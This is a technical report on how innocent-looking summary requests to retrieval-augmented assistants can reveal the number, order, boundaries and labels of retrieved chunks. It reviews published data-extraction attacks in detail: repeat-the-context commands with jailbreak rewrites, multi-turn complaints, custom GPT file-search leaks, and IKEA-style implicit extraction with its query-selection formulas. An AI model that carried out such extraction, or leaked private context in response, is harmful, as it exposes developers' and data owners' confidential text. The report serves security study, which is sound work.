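# How ordinary questions reveal the order and boundaries of retrieved text in language model systems, and how to prevent it

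## How a retrieval system builds the text a language model reads

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model and a store of documents. A search system fetches passages relevant to the question, a program copies them into the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Companies use RAG to build assistants that answer questions from handbooks, support tickets and other private text the model wasn't trained on. Users see the assistant's answers, but normally not the passages or how the program arranged them.

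Answers can still reveal the layout of the prompt. Someone who asks only for summaries may learn how many passages the prompt held, their order, where each one was cut and what labels the program gave them. These details can help an attacker copy the documents or interfere with the search. No published study seems to have measured how well this works with innocent-looking questions, so this report relies on related experiments and calculations. Following them requires some knowledge of how the program builds the prompt.

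### Cutting, searching and ranking

Descriptions of the process differ mainly in how finely they divide it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists seven stages, while *RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists four. Before anyone asks a question, a program converts web pages, PDFs and tables into plain text, keeps headings, dates and authors' names as metadata, and cuts the text into chunks. It usually measures the chunks in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes, which average about four characters in English. Some splitters cut at the end of a sentence or section, but the simplest ones cut after a fixed number of tokens, even in the middle of a sentence.

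Such a cut can separate a rule from its exception. Developers therefore let neighbouring chunks overlap, so that the end of one chunk is repeated at the start of the next. If each chunk has s tokens and overlaps the next by o tokens, a new chunk starts every s − o tokens. Chunk i begins at token (i − 1)(s − o) + 1 and runs for s tokens, or until the document ends.

A retrieval system might split a company's 1,200-token leave policy into chunks of 512 tokens with an overlap of 128, the values Microsoft suggests as a starting point for its Azure search service. A new chunk then starts every 384 tokens. Policy chunk 1 holds tokens 1–512, policy chunk 2 holds tokens 385–896, and policy chunk 3 holds tokens 769–1200 and is shorter because the policy ends there. The store holds tokens 385–512 and 769–896 twice, which brings the total to 1,456 tokens.

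Real chunks can break off mid-sentence and repeat text from the chunk before. Microsoft shows two consecutive chunks from a NASA book about the Earth at night. The first ends after the words "the area between light and", and the second starts again from the beginning of the preceding sentence, repeating those words. Each chunk includes the source file's path and a page number.

An embedding model next converts every chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the same model converts the question too. The system then scores each chunk by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In the notation of *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* (2024), the score of chunk c_i for question q is

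s_i = cos(emb(q), emb(c_i)),

and a score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Sorting the chunks by falling score gives each one its retrieval rank. The first k chunks in the list are the top-k.

Many systems combine vector search with keyword search, which finds exact terms that vector search can miss. Some also rewrite the question before searching, or search with several paraphrases and merge the results, as *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The system may therefore search for words the user didn't type.

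The ranking at this point is rough because the embedding model processes each chunk before the question exists. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) treats similarity between embeddings as a coarse proxy for relevance. A second model, the reranker, can rank chunks more accurately because it processes the question and a chunk together. It is too slow to run over a whole store, so developers apply it to a shortlist. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, reranked the first 25 results. One set-up in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) fetches eight chunks and keeps the best five after reranking. When a system has a reranker, the reranker's order becomes the final retrieval rank.

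Suppose someone asks the assistant how much leave the company allows for a long trip abroad, and the system keeps four chunks. Policy chunk 2 ranks first, followed by policy chunk 1, a chunk from a travel guide in the same store, and policy chunk 3. The travel guide doesn't help answer the question, but irrelevant chunks like this are common. Cuconasu and colleagues found that for more than 60% of their test questions, the top ten results included at least one highly distracting passage, meaning one that didn't contain the answer but made a model likely to attempt one.

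### Three kinds of order

The policy chunks have a document order of 1, 2, 3. All four chunks also have a retrieval rank and a context order, which is their order in the prompt. The developer chooses the rule that sets the context order.

| Rule for laying out the chunks | Context order in the leave-policy example |
|---|---|
| Retrieval rank, best match first | policy 2, policy 1, travel guide, policy 3 |
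| Retrieval rank, best match last | policy 3, travel guide, policy 1, policy 2 |
| Document order | policy 1, policy 2, policy 3, with the travel guide before or after them |
| Random | any of 24 orders |

All four rules appear in published work. *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* describes best match first as the usual order and argues for document order instead. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) routinely puts its top five chunks in document order. The case for document order is strongest when the prompt is long. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) changed only the order of chunks in prompts containing up to 40,000 tokens from a single long document, with at most 100 tokens per chunk. At 30,000 tokens, or at least 300 chunks,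 document order gave 93.1% correct answers on a multiple-choice test, compared with 87.8% for similarity order.

The order of passages hardly affects accuracy when there are only a few. Cuconasu and colleagues gave several models the same five passages best first, best last, shuffled, and in two orders tailored to each model's behavior. None of the other orders differed significantly in accuracy from shuffling. Developers whose systems retrieve only a few passages therefore have no strong reason, based on accuracy, to settle on one ordering rule, and an outsider cannot assume they use any particular one.

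A leaked context order therefore doesn't reveal the ranking on its own. If the leave-policy assistant puts the best match first, an outsider who works out that policy chunk 2 was at the top of the prompt must also know the layout rule to conclude that it was the best match. Under the document-order rule, the context order would reveal something about the document but almost nothing about the ranking.

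### One sequence of tokens

In the last step before the model runs, the program assembles the text. It may first drop duplicate chunks or favour recent sources, as *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends, and then it pastes the remaining chunks into a template. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses a simple template with a one-line instruction to answer from the context, then the chunks joined end to end, then the question.

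Most developers add a wrapper to each chunk, meaning the labels, tags, numbers and file names that separate it from its neighbours. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, recommends enclosing each document in tags that include an index number and the source file's name, and placing the documents above the question. In the example, this would give policy chunk 2 the index number 1, because it comes first in the prompt, and put a file name such as "leave_policy.pdf" directly above text that starts at token 385.

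Yao and colleagues compress the whole procedure into one line:

a = G(wrapper(q, D_k(q))).

Here D_k(q) is the set of k passages retrieved for question q, G is the language model and a is the answer. (They use "wrapper" more broadly, for the template that joins the question and the passages.) The formula shows that the model has a single input. The developer's instructions, file names, chunks and question arrive as one sequence of tokens, which the model continues one token at a time.

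Tags mark where the policy text stops and the instructions start, but they are more tokens in the same sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a language model makes no distinction internally between data and instructions, and that there is "only ever 'next token'". A database can keep a command separate from the values a user supplies, but current language models enforce no such boundary within a prompt. *ASIDE* (2025) traces part of the weakness to the first layer, where a conventional model gives a word the same vector in an instruction as in a document, and proposes rotating the vectors of document text so that the two differ.

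A file name or an index number is therefore as available to the model as the number of days' leave. Whether the model includes the file name or index number in an answer depends on the question and on how the developer trained and instructed the model.

### Structure as distinct from content

Context structure has four parts: the number of retrieved chunks, their order, their boundaries and their wrappers. The example has four chunks, in the order policy 2, policy 1, travel guide, policy 3. The boundaries are the points where each chunk starts and ends. Policy 2 runs from token 385 to token 896 of the policy, for example, and policy 1 starts at token 1. The wrappers are the index numbers, tags and file names.

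Content is the information in the chunks. Rewording every sentence of the leave policy without changing its meaning preserves both content and structure, while shuffling the four chunks preserves the content but changes the order. An answer which states that staff get 25 days of leave a year discloses content. If it adds that the third passage concerns travel, or that the first begins mid-sentence, it also discloses structure, even if it uses none of the policy's words.

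The parts also differ in whether they change from one question to the next. A developer normally fixes the boundaries when the documents go into the store, so clues from many questions can help locate the same boundary, such as a cut at token 512. The system orders the chunks anew for each question. The number of chunks stays the same if the developer has fixed k, but varies if the system fills a token budget, as Laitenberger and colleagues did, or removes duplicates. The wrapper keeps its format, but the numbers in it change. An attacker who asks many questions can therefore learn more about the parts that stay the same.

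### The outsider and the questions

The attacker is an outsider with a normal account who types questions and gets answers. They cannot see the prompt, similarity scores or chunk identifiers, and they cannot add documents to the store. They know roughly what the assistant is about, since this is usually clear from the product's description, and they may ask many questions. Yao and colleagues assume much the same attacker and allow up to 1,000 queries.

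An explicit attack adds an open instruction to repeat the retrieved text, while an implicit attack asks harmless-looking questions and pieces together the system's legitimate answers. An ordinary-looking question is implicit because a normal user might ask it and it doesn't ask the system to reveal its prompt or ignore instructions. One example is "Summarise what the documents say about leave, in the order they say it." Filters that search for attack phrases have little to detect in such a question.

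How much an outsider must infer depends largely on what the service displays. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) distinguishes services that show the full ranking, services that show the top-k passages in no reliable order, and services that return only a written answer. The outsider considered here sees only the written answer. If a product also lists its sources beside each answer, part of the structure is visible without any inference.

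Answers can still reveal information about the system that produced them. Garra and colleagues identified the embedding model from answers alone in 92.5% of cases. Their result does not directly show that ordinary questions can reveal the layout of a prompt. They had to identify only one component, which is much less to infer than a prompt's layout, and they used queries that a program had optimised for each candidate model, which look very different from ordinary questions.

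### Measuring how much an answer repeats

Studies of leakage measure how closely an answer follows the retrieved text. Two common measures come from research on automatic summaries. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a family of scores for comparing a machine's summary with summaries written by people. One of them, ROUGE-N, is based on n-gram overlap. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and n-gram overlap is the share of one text's n-grams that also occur in the other. Another, ROUGE-L, uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Leakage studies compare the answer with the retrieved text instead of a human summary.

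Suppose the policy reads "Staff may carry over five days of unused leave" (nine words) and the assistant answers "Staff may carry five unused days of leave" (eight words). The policy sentence contains eight two-word runs. Three of them, "staff may", "may carry" and "days of", also appear in the answer, so the two-word overlap is 3/8, or 0.38. The longest common subsequence is "staff may carry five days of leave", at seven words. That is 7/9 of the policy sentence and 7/8 of the answer. The harmonic mean of these fractions, the usual form of ROUGE-L, is 14/17, or 0.82. Yet the longest stretch copied word for word is three words, so ROUGE-L can be high even when there is very little verbatim copying.

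Order also affects the two scores differently. If a source has two ten-word sentences with no word repeated, and an answer copies both but swaps them, the answer keeps 18 of the source's 19 two-word runs, an overlap of 0.95. The longest common subsequence is only one sentence long, so ROUGE-L drops to 0.5. Neither score measures how many chunks there were or where a chunk was cut.

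## Why a request for a summary can disclose the retrieved text

To extract text from a private store, an outsider needs a single message that makes the search system return the chunks they want and makes the model reproduce those chunks in its answer. The outsider gains little if the search finds the right page of the leave policy but the model replies only "25 days", or if the model copies its whole prompt but the search keeps returning chunks the outsider already has.

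Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, wrote the message as two parts, one for each job:

q = {information} + {command}.

The information part contains words, such as the name of a disease, for the search system to match against the store. The command asks the model to repeat the retrieved text. For the leave-policy assistant, the information might be "leave for a long trip abroad", and the command would be an open request to repeat the context.

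The information and the command in a message interfere with each other because the embedding model turns the whole message into one vector. When Zeng and colleagues sent messages with varied information and no command to a medical database, the search returned 442 different records. With a long command added to every message, it returned only 266. They suggest that the long command made the messages more alike, so the search kept returning the same records.

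He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, later split the command in two. They call the information part the retrieval trigger. The extraction instruction asks the model to copy the retrieved text, and a "jailbreak operator" rewrites that instruction to get round the model's training or the developer's rules. Their formula for query number i is

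p̂_i = J(p_e) ⊕ t_i,

where p_e is the extraction instruction, J the jailbreak operator, t_i the retrieval trigger, and ⊕ the joining of two pieces of text. Only the trigger has the subscript i. It changes with every query, while an attacker can write the rest once and reuse it. This saves effort, but it also gives a filter the same suspicious sentence to look for each time.

He and colleagues ask the model to number the passages as it repeats them, so that a program can split the answer into separate documents. When the model complies, the attacker gets the text and also learns how many chunks there are and where each one ends. An attacker who can get such an open command past the defences does not need to infer the context's structure from summaries.

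### What open commands recovered in 2024

Early experiments, on models that are now old, show what a system discloses when a command works. Zeng and colleagues built one store from 500,000 emails of the energy company Enron and another from 200,000 online conversations between doctors and patients. Each email or conversation was one chunk, and the system retrieved two chunks per question. The researchers counted a prompt as successful if the answer copied at least 20 tokens from the store. With GPT-3.5-turbo and the medical store, 115 of 250 prompts succeeded when the information part was random web text, and 183 succeeded when it named a disease. The prompts that named diseases also retrieved more distinct conversations, 445 compared with 331.

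Retrieving more chunks per question hardly helped with extraction. In the untargeted test on the emails, raising k from 1 to 4 increased the number of distinct chunks retrieved from 239 to 921, but GPT-3.5-turbo copied from only 101 of them, compared with 118 when k was 1. Zeng and colleagues found that a model asked to repeat everything often gave an excerpt from just one of the retrieved documents. The number of passages in such an answer therefore doesn't reliably show how many were in the prompt.

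Several of the published answers begin the repeated passage with the label "Context:", and the medical ones continue with "Input:". "Input:" is part of the stored records, but Zeng and colleagues don't explain where "Context:" came from. It may have been in their prompt template, or the model may have taken the word from the command to repeat the context. An outsider couldn't tell which from the answer, and might wrongly conclude that the system adds this label to retrieved text.

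In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and uploaded files. A simple request to repeat the context failed, so they asked each GPT to run its own file search and display the result. As of March 2024, all 25 randomly chosen GPTs disclosed stored text within two queries, 17 of them after one. Each query yielded about 750 words on average.

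Qi and colleagues asked 100 questions of a GPT that held the seven Harry Potter books and recovered 41.73% of the first book, which has 77,000 words. With another 100 questions, they recovered only 3.22% of a collection of recent Wikipedia articles, but that collection was about 20 times as long and the questions weren't about any particular article.

The Harry Potter output included line markers that the file browser had added. In the example Qi and colleagues print, the markers run from L3049 to L3072, one at the start of each line, and they locate the passage within the uploaded file more precisely than a summary could. The GPT also returned its chunks in order, which Qi and colleagues relied on when they rebuilt the first book from the beginning of each output.

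Qi and colleagues' tests on open models measured only copying, not the order of chunks, because the default system retrieved one chunk per question. Ten models answered 230 questions, each with a request to copy the preceding text. The similarity between answer and chunk, measured by ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100, was 80.4 for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 99.2 for Qwen1.5-Chat-72b, but only 46.1 for SOLAR-10.7b. They also compared four models with versions trained to follow instructions, which scored 66 points higher on average. A model that copies its prompt on request is mostly just following instructions, but with text the developer wanted to keep private.

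A model that refuses once may still comply later in the conversation. In *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) gave ten models a prompt with task instructions and two retrieved documents of about 100 words each. They first asked a normal question about news, medicine, law or finance and added a request for the prompt's contents. In a second message, they complained that the model had forgotten to reveal the contents and repeated the request. They counted the attack as successful when ROUGE-L recall, the share of the original that reappeared in the same order, was at least 0.90 for either the instructions or the documents. The success rate rose from 17.7% after the first message to 86.2% after the second, and for GPT-4 from 1.6% to 99.9%.

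Some of those successes leaked only the developer's instructions. The rate at which the documents leaked, with or without the instructions, rose from 13.4% to 73.2% for the seven proprietary models and from 15.8% to 80.3% for the three open ones. Both messages openly ask for the prompt's contents, so neither looks like an ordinary question. But users of a document assistant do complain about incomplete answers, and one could naturally write "you left out one of the sources" after a summary. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test such complaints.

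### How a summary does the work of a command

Zeng and colleagues also tested messages without the command to repeat the context. In one test on the medical store, using Llama-2-7b-chat, each message only asked for information or advice about a disease. Of 250 such messages, 46 led the model to copy at least 20 tokens from a stored conversation, compared with 127 when the command followed the question. Copying was probably more likely with this store than it would be with a leave policy, because the store contained doctors' replies to similar questions and a model could answer well by reusing one.

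Messages made of random web text with no command did far worse on the same store, at 12 out of 250. Zeng and colleagues attribute the low extraction without a clear command to the model's difficulty in working out what to reproduce. A request for a summary removes that difficulty.

"Summarise what the documents say about leave" has the same two parts as the attack, information and a command. "About leave" is the information, and "Summarise what the documents say" acts as the command because it directs the model to describe all the retrieved text. To tell someone how many days' leave they get, the model needs only one sentence from one chunk and can ignore the rest of the prompt. A request for a summary makes every chunk relevant, possibly even the stray one from the travel guide.

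The phrase "the documents" is also ambiguous. The user means the company's policies, but the model has only the four chunks in its prompt, so it summarises those. The answer therefore describes the contents of one prompt, although it looks like a description of the whole store.

Summarising documents is the assistant's task, so a request for a summary doesn't conflict with it. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that an injected request succeeds more often when it fits the task the developer set, so they attached their own request to a normal question. A developer can forbid the model to repeat its context and inconvenience few users, but a document assistant that won't summarise documents loses much of its purpose.

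An outsider who disguises an attempt to extract text as a request for a summary loses some of the original wording, because a summary shortens and rephrases. For the same reason, summarising can also protect text, as when Zeng and colleagues had another model condense each chunk before the answering model read it. But rephrasing doesn't necessarily change the number of chunks or their order, so a summary may be a rather good way to learn how the prompt presented a document, even though it is a poor way to copy one.

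How much a summary reveals about the order and boundaries of the retrieved text depends partly on the developer's instructions. The system prompt that Qi and colleagues extracted from a custom GPT in early 2024 included, among its rules for web pages, "Organize responses to flow well, not by source or by citation". The rule was presumably meant to make answers readable, but following it also weakens the link between the order of the sources and the order of the answer. A user's request for one summary per source conflicts with this rule, so the result depends on which instruction the model follows.

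### Four kinds of request

The earlier leave-policy prompt has policy chunk 2 at the top, the travel guide third, and a number and file name on each chunk. The table shows what four ordinary requests could expose, based on how the prompt is built rather than on measurements of real answers.

| Request | An answer that would give something away | Structure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| An overall summary | Rules from the middle of the policy come before rules from its beginning | Some of the order |
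| A summary source by source | Four separate summaries, one of them about travel | The number and order of chunks, and roughly where each one starts and ends |
| A list of the sources used | "leave_policy.pdf" three times and a travel guide once | The wrappers, and often the number and order |
| The exact wording of a rule | A quotation that starts or stops in the middle of a sentence | One boundary |

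The overall summary exposes the least because a good model merges the three policy chunks, drops repeated rules and may leave out the travel guide. But the summary can still follow the order of topics in the retrieved text. If it covers carrying over leave before the basic entitlement, policy chunk 2 may have been at the top of the prompt. The model may also have put the carry-over rules first because the question was about a long trip, and a reader can't tell from a single answer which explanation is right.

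An outsider can ask for a summary of each source to get the model to divide its answer the way the retrieved text is divided. But "source" could mean a chunk or a file. A model that treats each numbered passage as a source will write four summaries. One that goes by file name will write two, and an outsider who concludes that k is 2 will be wrong. Chunk-by-chunk summaries can also reveal overlap, because a rule in the text that policy chunks 1 and 2 share may appear in both of their summaries.

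Users have good reasons to want a list of sources, but such a list can expose the wrapper even if it quotes none of the policy. It doesn't reveal boundaries unless the labels include page numbers, as they do in Microsoft's NASA example. The list is also less reliable than it looks, because the model may remove duplicates, put the names in alphabetical order or include only the passages it relied on.

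A request for exact wording is the closest of these to an attack. An employee in a dispute over leave may need the precise text of one rule, and a question about that rule looks normal. Asking for the exact wording of everything would repeat Zeng and colleagues' command. The quotation can expose a boundary if policy chunk 1 breaks off in mid-sentence at token 512 and the model copies up to the break. If the model also has policy chunk 2, the overlap lets it quote the whole sentence, which can hide the boundary. Qi and colleagues also noticed that models tend to continue an incomplete chunk in their own words instead of moving on to the next one, which would cover the cut with invented text. Checks on finished answers can catch long quotations most easily.

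An outsider could send all four requests and combine the answers, but the system normally runs a new search for each message. "List the sources on leave" and "give the exact wording on leave" produce different vectors and may retrieve different chunks, so the four answers might be based on four different prompts. Follow-up questions avoid this problem only if the product keeps the earlier chunks in the conversation.

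### How much depends on the model

By 2026 the models in these systems had improved a great deal, and Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, tested six published attacks against 14 of them. Their measurements keep the two jobs of a query apart. If N questions each retrieve k chunks, the best an attacker can do is to obtain kN different chunks. Retrieval coverage is the number of different chunks the search returned, as a share of kN. The trigger rate is the share of questions that made the model leak, which Zhang and colleagues define as reproducing more than half of some retrieved chunk by ROUGE-L recall. Leakage is the number of different chunks that came out, again as a share of kN. They found that

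leakage ≈ retrieval coverage × trigger rate.

The table shows their results for Zeng and colleagues' attack on the Enron emails, with 200 questions per test. Each figure is an average over three versions of the retrieval system. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

| Model | Retrieval coverage | Trigger rate | Product | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 87.4% | 88.5% | 77.3% | 72.3% |
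| GPT-5.1 | 87.0% | 84.5% | 73.5% | 69.5% |
| o4-mini | 83.3% | 31.7% | 26.4% | 20.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 85.5% | 14.0% | 12.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 87.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The search returned nearly the same share of new chunks every time, and almost all the variation came from whether the model followed the command. RAG-Thief, another of the six attacks, obtained 64.4% from DeepSeek-V3 on the same emails, even though that model looks safe in this table. A model's resistance to one command is weak evidence of its resistance to a different one, and even weaker evidence of how it would respond to a request for a summary.

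Zhang and colleagues found that, across models, leakage tended to rise with scores on a test of instruction-following (a correlation of 0.58). It also rose with faithfulness, the degree to which answers stick to the retrieved text. The leakage tests mostly used open commands, so applying these findings to summaries is an inference, though a plausible one. A model that follows instructions closely should be better at going through its sources one by one when a user asks for that, and a faithful summary should keep more of each source. Developers want both qualities and can't remove them just to keep a prompt's layout private.

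Some common additions to a retrieval system help the attacker a little. A program that rewrites questions before the search raised retrieval coverage and made it steadier, so even clumsy questions found new chunks. Reranking changed very little. A detector that screened questions for hostile intent cut leakage to below 1% for most attacks in one test, but leakage still reached 59.6% when Zhang and colleagues disguised the command as a harmless task.

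### Collecting knowledge with ordinary questions

The attacks most similar to ordinary use do not use a command. In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) introduced one such attack, the Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack (IKEA). A program asks natural-sounding questions, stores the answers and uses them to choose what to ask next. This process, called knowledge extraction, does not require the documents' exact wording.

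IKEA starts from the assistant's topic. A language model suggests related terms, and the program keeps those that are close enough to the topic but not too close to one another. Wang and colleagues call these anchor concepts. For the leave-policy assistant, they might include "parental leave", "sick pay" and "sabbatical". The program picks one concept and has the language model write a question whose embedding is close to the concept's, such as "How do sabbaticals work here?"

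Past answers then affect which concept comes next. If the assistant refused a question, or gave an answer that had little to do with it, similar concepts receive a penalty. The probability of choosing concept w is

P(w) ∝ exp(β Σ_h ψ(w, h)),

where the sum runs over all earlier exchanges h, and ψ(w, h) is zero unless w resembles the question in a failed exchange, in which case it is negative. The constant β sets how heavily failures count. If the store contains nothing about pensions, the program soon stops asking about them.

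After a useful answer, IKEA tries to move to neighbouring material through what Wang and colleagues call directed mutation. It looks for a new concept that is close to the answer but far from the question. Let s be cosine similarity, q the question and y the answer. A candidate w qualifies if

s(w, y) ≥ γ · s(q, y),

with γ between 0 and 1, and the program takes the qualifying candidate with the lowest s(w, q). Say the answer about sabbaticals mentions that staff on unpaid leave must arrange their own insurance. "Insurance during leave" is close to that answer and further from the original question, so it could come next. The program carries on in this way until a question or answer is too similar to an earlier one, or the assistant refuses. Then it goes back to the list of anchor concepts.

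Wang and colleagues ran 256 questions against each of three stores: medical conversations, questions and answers about Harry Potter, and entries about Pokémon. Their main measure, extraction efficiency, also divides the number of different documents extracted by kN. With Llama 3.1 8B and no defences, IKEA scored 0.87, 0.67 and 0.61 on the three stores. With filters on incoming questions, it scored 0.88, 0.65 and 0.56, while two attacks that rely on commands or jailbreaks fell to zero. IKEA did nearly as well when it had to guess the assistant's topic.

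These figures are not shares of the whole store. If a system passes four chunks to the model for each question, as theirs did in a follow-up test, 256 questions can retrieve at most 1,024 chunks, and the medical data set has 112,000 rows. *Silent Leaks* claims in its introduction to extract over 91% of text chunks, which for a store of that size can only mean 91% of the chunks the questions could have returned. Even read that way, the figure is higher than the best one in the main table.

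A better test of the harm is whether the stolen knowledge is useful. Wang and colleagues built a substitute assistant from the answers to 512 questions about 1,000 Pokémon entries. With the question filters on during extraction, the substitute answered 43% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while substitutes built with the two rival attacks answered none correctly. The original system, with the same filters, scored 92% on Pokémon multiple-choice questions. The substitute had gained some of the original's knowledge, but its score seems too low to support the claim in the paper's abstract that the two performed comparably.

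Zhang and colleagues measured much less leakage when they tested IKEA themselves, between 1.0% and 30.6% on their six main models. Much of the gap probably comes from scoring. Zhang and colleagues required an answer to reproduce over half of a chunk, in order, whereas Wang and colleagues report a literal overlap of only 0.27 to 0.30 between IKEA's answers and the documents. Scoring can't explain why the intent detector cut IKEA's leakage from 13.6% to 0.3% in one setting, when Wang and colleagues had found that similar filters made almost no difference. The two groups used different filters, models and stores, so it is still unclear how reliably IKEA's questions pass for a normal user's.

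RAGCrawler, an attack by Yao and colleagues, has the same goal as IKEA but records what it learns in a knowledge graph rather than a list of past questions and answers. The graph maps the people, things and relations mentioned in earlier answers, and RAGCrawler aims new questions at the parts that look incomplete. This suits a store in which documents refer to one another, because a name in one answer can lead to the document that explains it.

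To evaluate their attacks, Wang and colleagues compare the meaning and wording of the answers with the documents, and Yao and colleagues mainly measure how much of the store the questions have covered. Neither group reports whether the answers followed the context order, how many chunks each prompt held or where the chunks were cut. The low literal overlap in IKEA's results doesn't show whether the answers kept that order, since an answer can reword every sentence of its sources and still follow their sequence.

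## How a summary reveals the order of the retrieved chunks

When the leave-policy assistant summarises its four chunks, their order in the prompt can affect which rules come first, how the citations are numbered and how much space each chunk gets. The citation numbers are the most direct evidence of that order. If the wrapper numbers the chunks from 1 to 4 and the assistant cites source 3 after a sentence about travel, the travel guide is third in the prompt. The highest number cited is also a minimum for k, the number of chunks retrieved.

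But a product can renumber its citations before displaying them, so that the first source cited in the answer becomes 1, the next 2, and so on. The numbers then show only the order in which the answer mentions its sources. An outsider can often tell whether this has happened. An answer that opens by citing source 7 probably uses the numbers from the prompt, while numbers that always start at 1 and rise without gaps probably come from renumbering. If the numbers don't help, or there aren't any, the outsider has to rely on the order and length of what the assistant writes, which are much weaker clues.

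### How closely answers follow the order of their sources

In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) directly measured the order in which answers mention retrieved passages. They took 301 topics, each with a ranked list of 20 passages, from a 2024 evaluation exercise for retrieval systems. For each topic, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote three answers of about 250 words: a bulleted list, an essay and a news article. Paid writers did the same with the same passages.

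The researchers then compared the rank of each cited passage with its position in the answer. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the answer cites the passages exactly in ranked order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if the answer reverses the ranking.

| Style of answer | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Essay | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| News article | 0.30 | 0.33 |
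| Average | 0.29 | 0.39 |

If the positions follow a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.29 means that about 60 of every 100 pairs of cited passages appear in ranked order, compared with 50 by chance. Gienapp and colleagues conclude that both the model and the people mostly treated the passages as an unordered set.

GPT-4o's bulleted lists followed the ranking less closely than its essays or news articles did. Among the texts people wrote, bulleted lists followed it most closely. From a brief look at the lists, Gienapp and colleagues found that the model mainly built each bullet around one aspect of the topic and drew on several passages for it, while people tended to work down the ranking and reuse the wording of the passages. Asking for a separate summary of each source would discourage the model from merging passages, but the experiment didn't test this.

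The correlation also varied a lot from answer to answer. Gienapp and colleagues give margins of 0.39 to 0.48 around GPT-4o's averages. They label these margins 95% confidence intervals, but an interval for the average of about 300 answers would be far narrower, so the margins probably describe the spread among individual answers. If they are standard deviations and the spread is roughly bell-shaped, about a quarter of the answers had a correlation below zero. Someone who inferred the ranking from one of those answers would do worse than by guessing, and could not tell this from the answer itself.

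These correlations cover only the passages that an answer cited. GPT-4o cited 9.2 of the 20 on average, so a typical answer doesn't reveal the order of the rest. However, GPT-4o cited passages near the top of the ranking more often, so an outsider who notices that a chunk from an earlier answer is missing from a new one has some reason to think that it ranked low or that the search didn't return it.

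### How much space the first source gets

A model may also devote more of its summary to the first source in the prompt. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) tested this with 120 news articles about abortion, sorted into 40 groups of three. Each group had one article that supported abortion rights, one that opposed them and one that was neutral, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each group in all six possible orders, so each article appeared in each position twice.

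Ma compared every overview with each of its three articles, using three measures. ROUGE-L measures shared wording. BERTScore matches each word with the word closest in meaning in the other text, so it also counts paraphrases. SummaC estimates whether the article supports the statements in the overview. Position significantly affected only BERTScore, on which an article scored 0.021 to 0.038 higher in first place than in second or third. Scores for second and third place didn't differ significantly, so this clue could at best identify the first source.

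The size of the effect matters more to an outsider than its statistical significance. Ma reports it as eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that position accounts for, which was 0.072 for supportive articles, 0.071 for neutral ones and 0.038 for opposing ones. At least 92% of the variation therefore came from something else, such as differences between the articles.

If the scores follow a bell curve, Ma's test statistics imply that a random overview written with the supportive article first would score higher than a random one written with it second about 68 times out of 100. The same calculation for the other articles and positions gives figures as low as 61, compared with 50 by chance. A difference of this size is easy to detect across 240 overviews, but a single overview's score is very weak evidence of where an article was placed.

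An outsider would probably do worse than this, because they don't have the source texts and can't calculate a BERTScore. They can only judge how much space each topic gets. If the assistant writes at length about carrying over leave, policy chunk 2 may have been at the top of the prompt, or the policy may have a lot of rules about it. Ma matched the articles for length, but real chunks vary in length. Policy chunk 3 is shorter than the other two and would probably get less space wherever it appeared in the prompt.

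Ma tested one model on one subject, and the preference for the first source is not universal. In *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) had seven models summarise sets of 90 tweets from three dialect groups. They measured how similar each summary was to each group's tweets and took the gap between the highest and lowest similarity. The average gap was between 0.09 and 0.14 when the tweets were sorted by group, depending on which group came first, and 0.04 when they were shuffled. In the sorted sets, the first group usually had the highest similarity.

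The order had the strongest effect on older models built for summarising, such as BART and PRIMERA. Claude 3 Opus had a gap of 0.05 or 0.06 in every arrangement, and the same dialect group was always the best represented. So an outsider who assumed that the best-represented group came first would have been wrong in two of the three sorted arrangements.

Newer models also differ in which position they cover most fully, at least with video. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) gave nine models two or four videos at a time and asked for a separate summary of each, much as a user might ask for a summary of each source. With pairs of short household videos, GPT-5.4 covered the first more fully and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second. With four such videos, both models covered the later ones slightly more fully. Results may differ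 for text, but an outsider who doesn't know which model the assistant uses can't assume that the fullest summary belongs to the first chunk.

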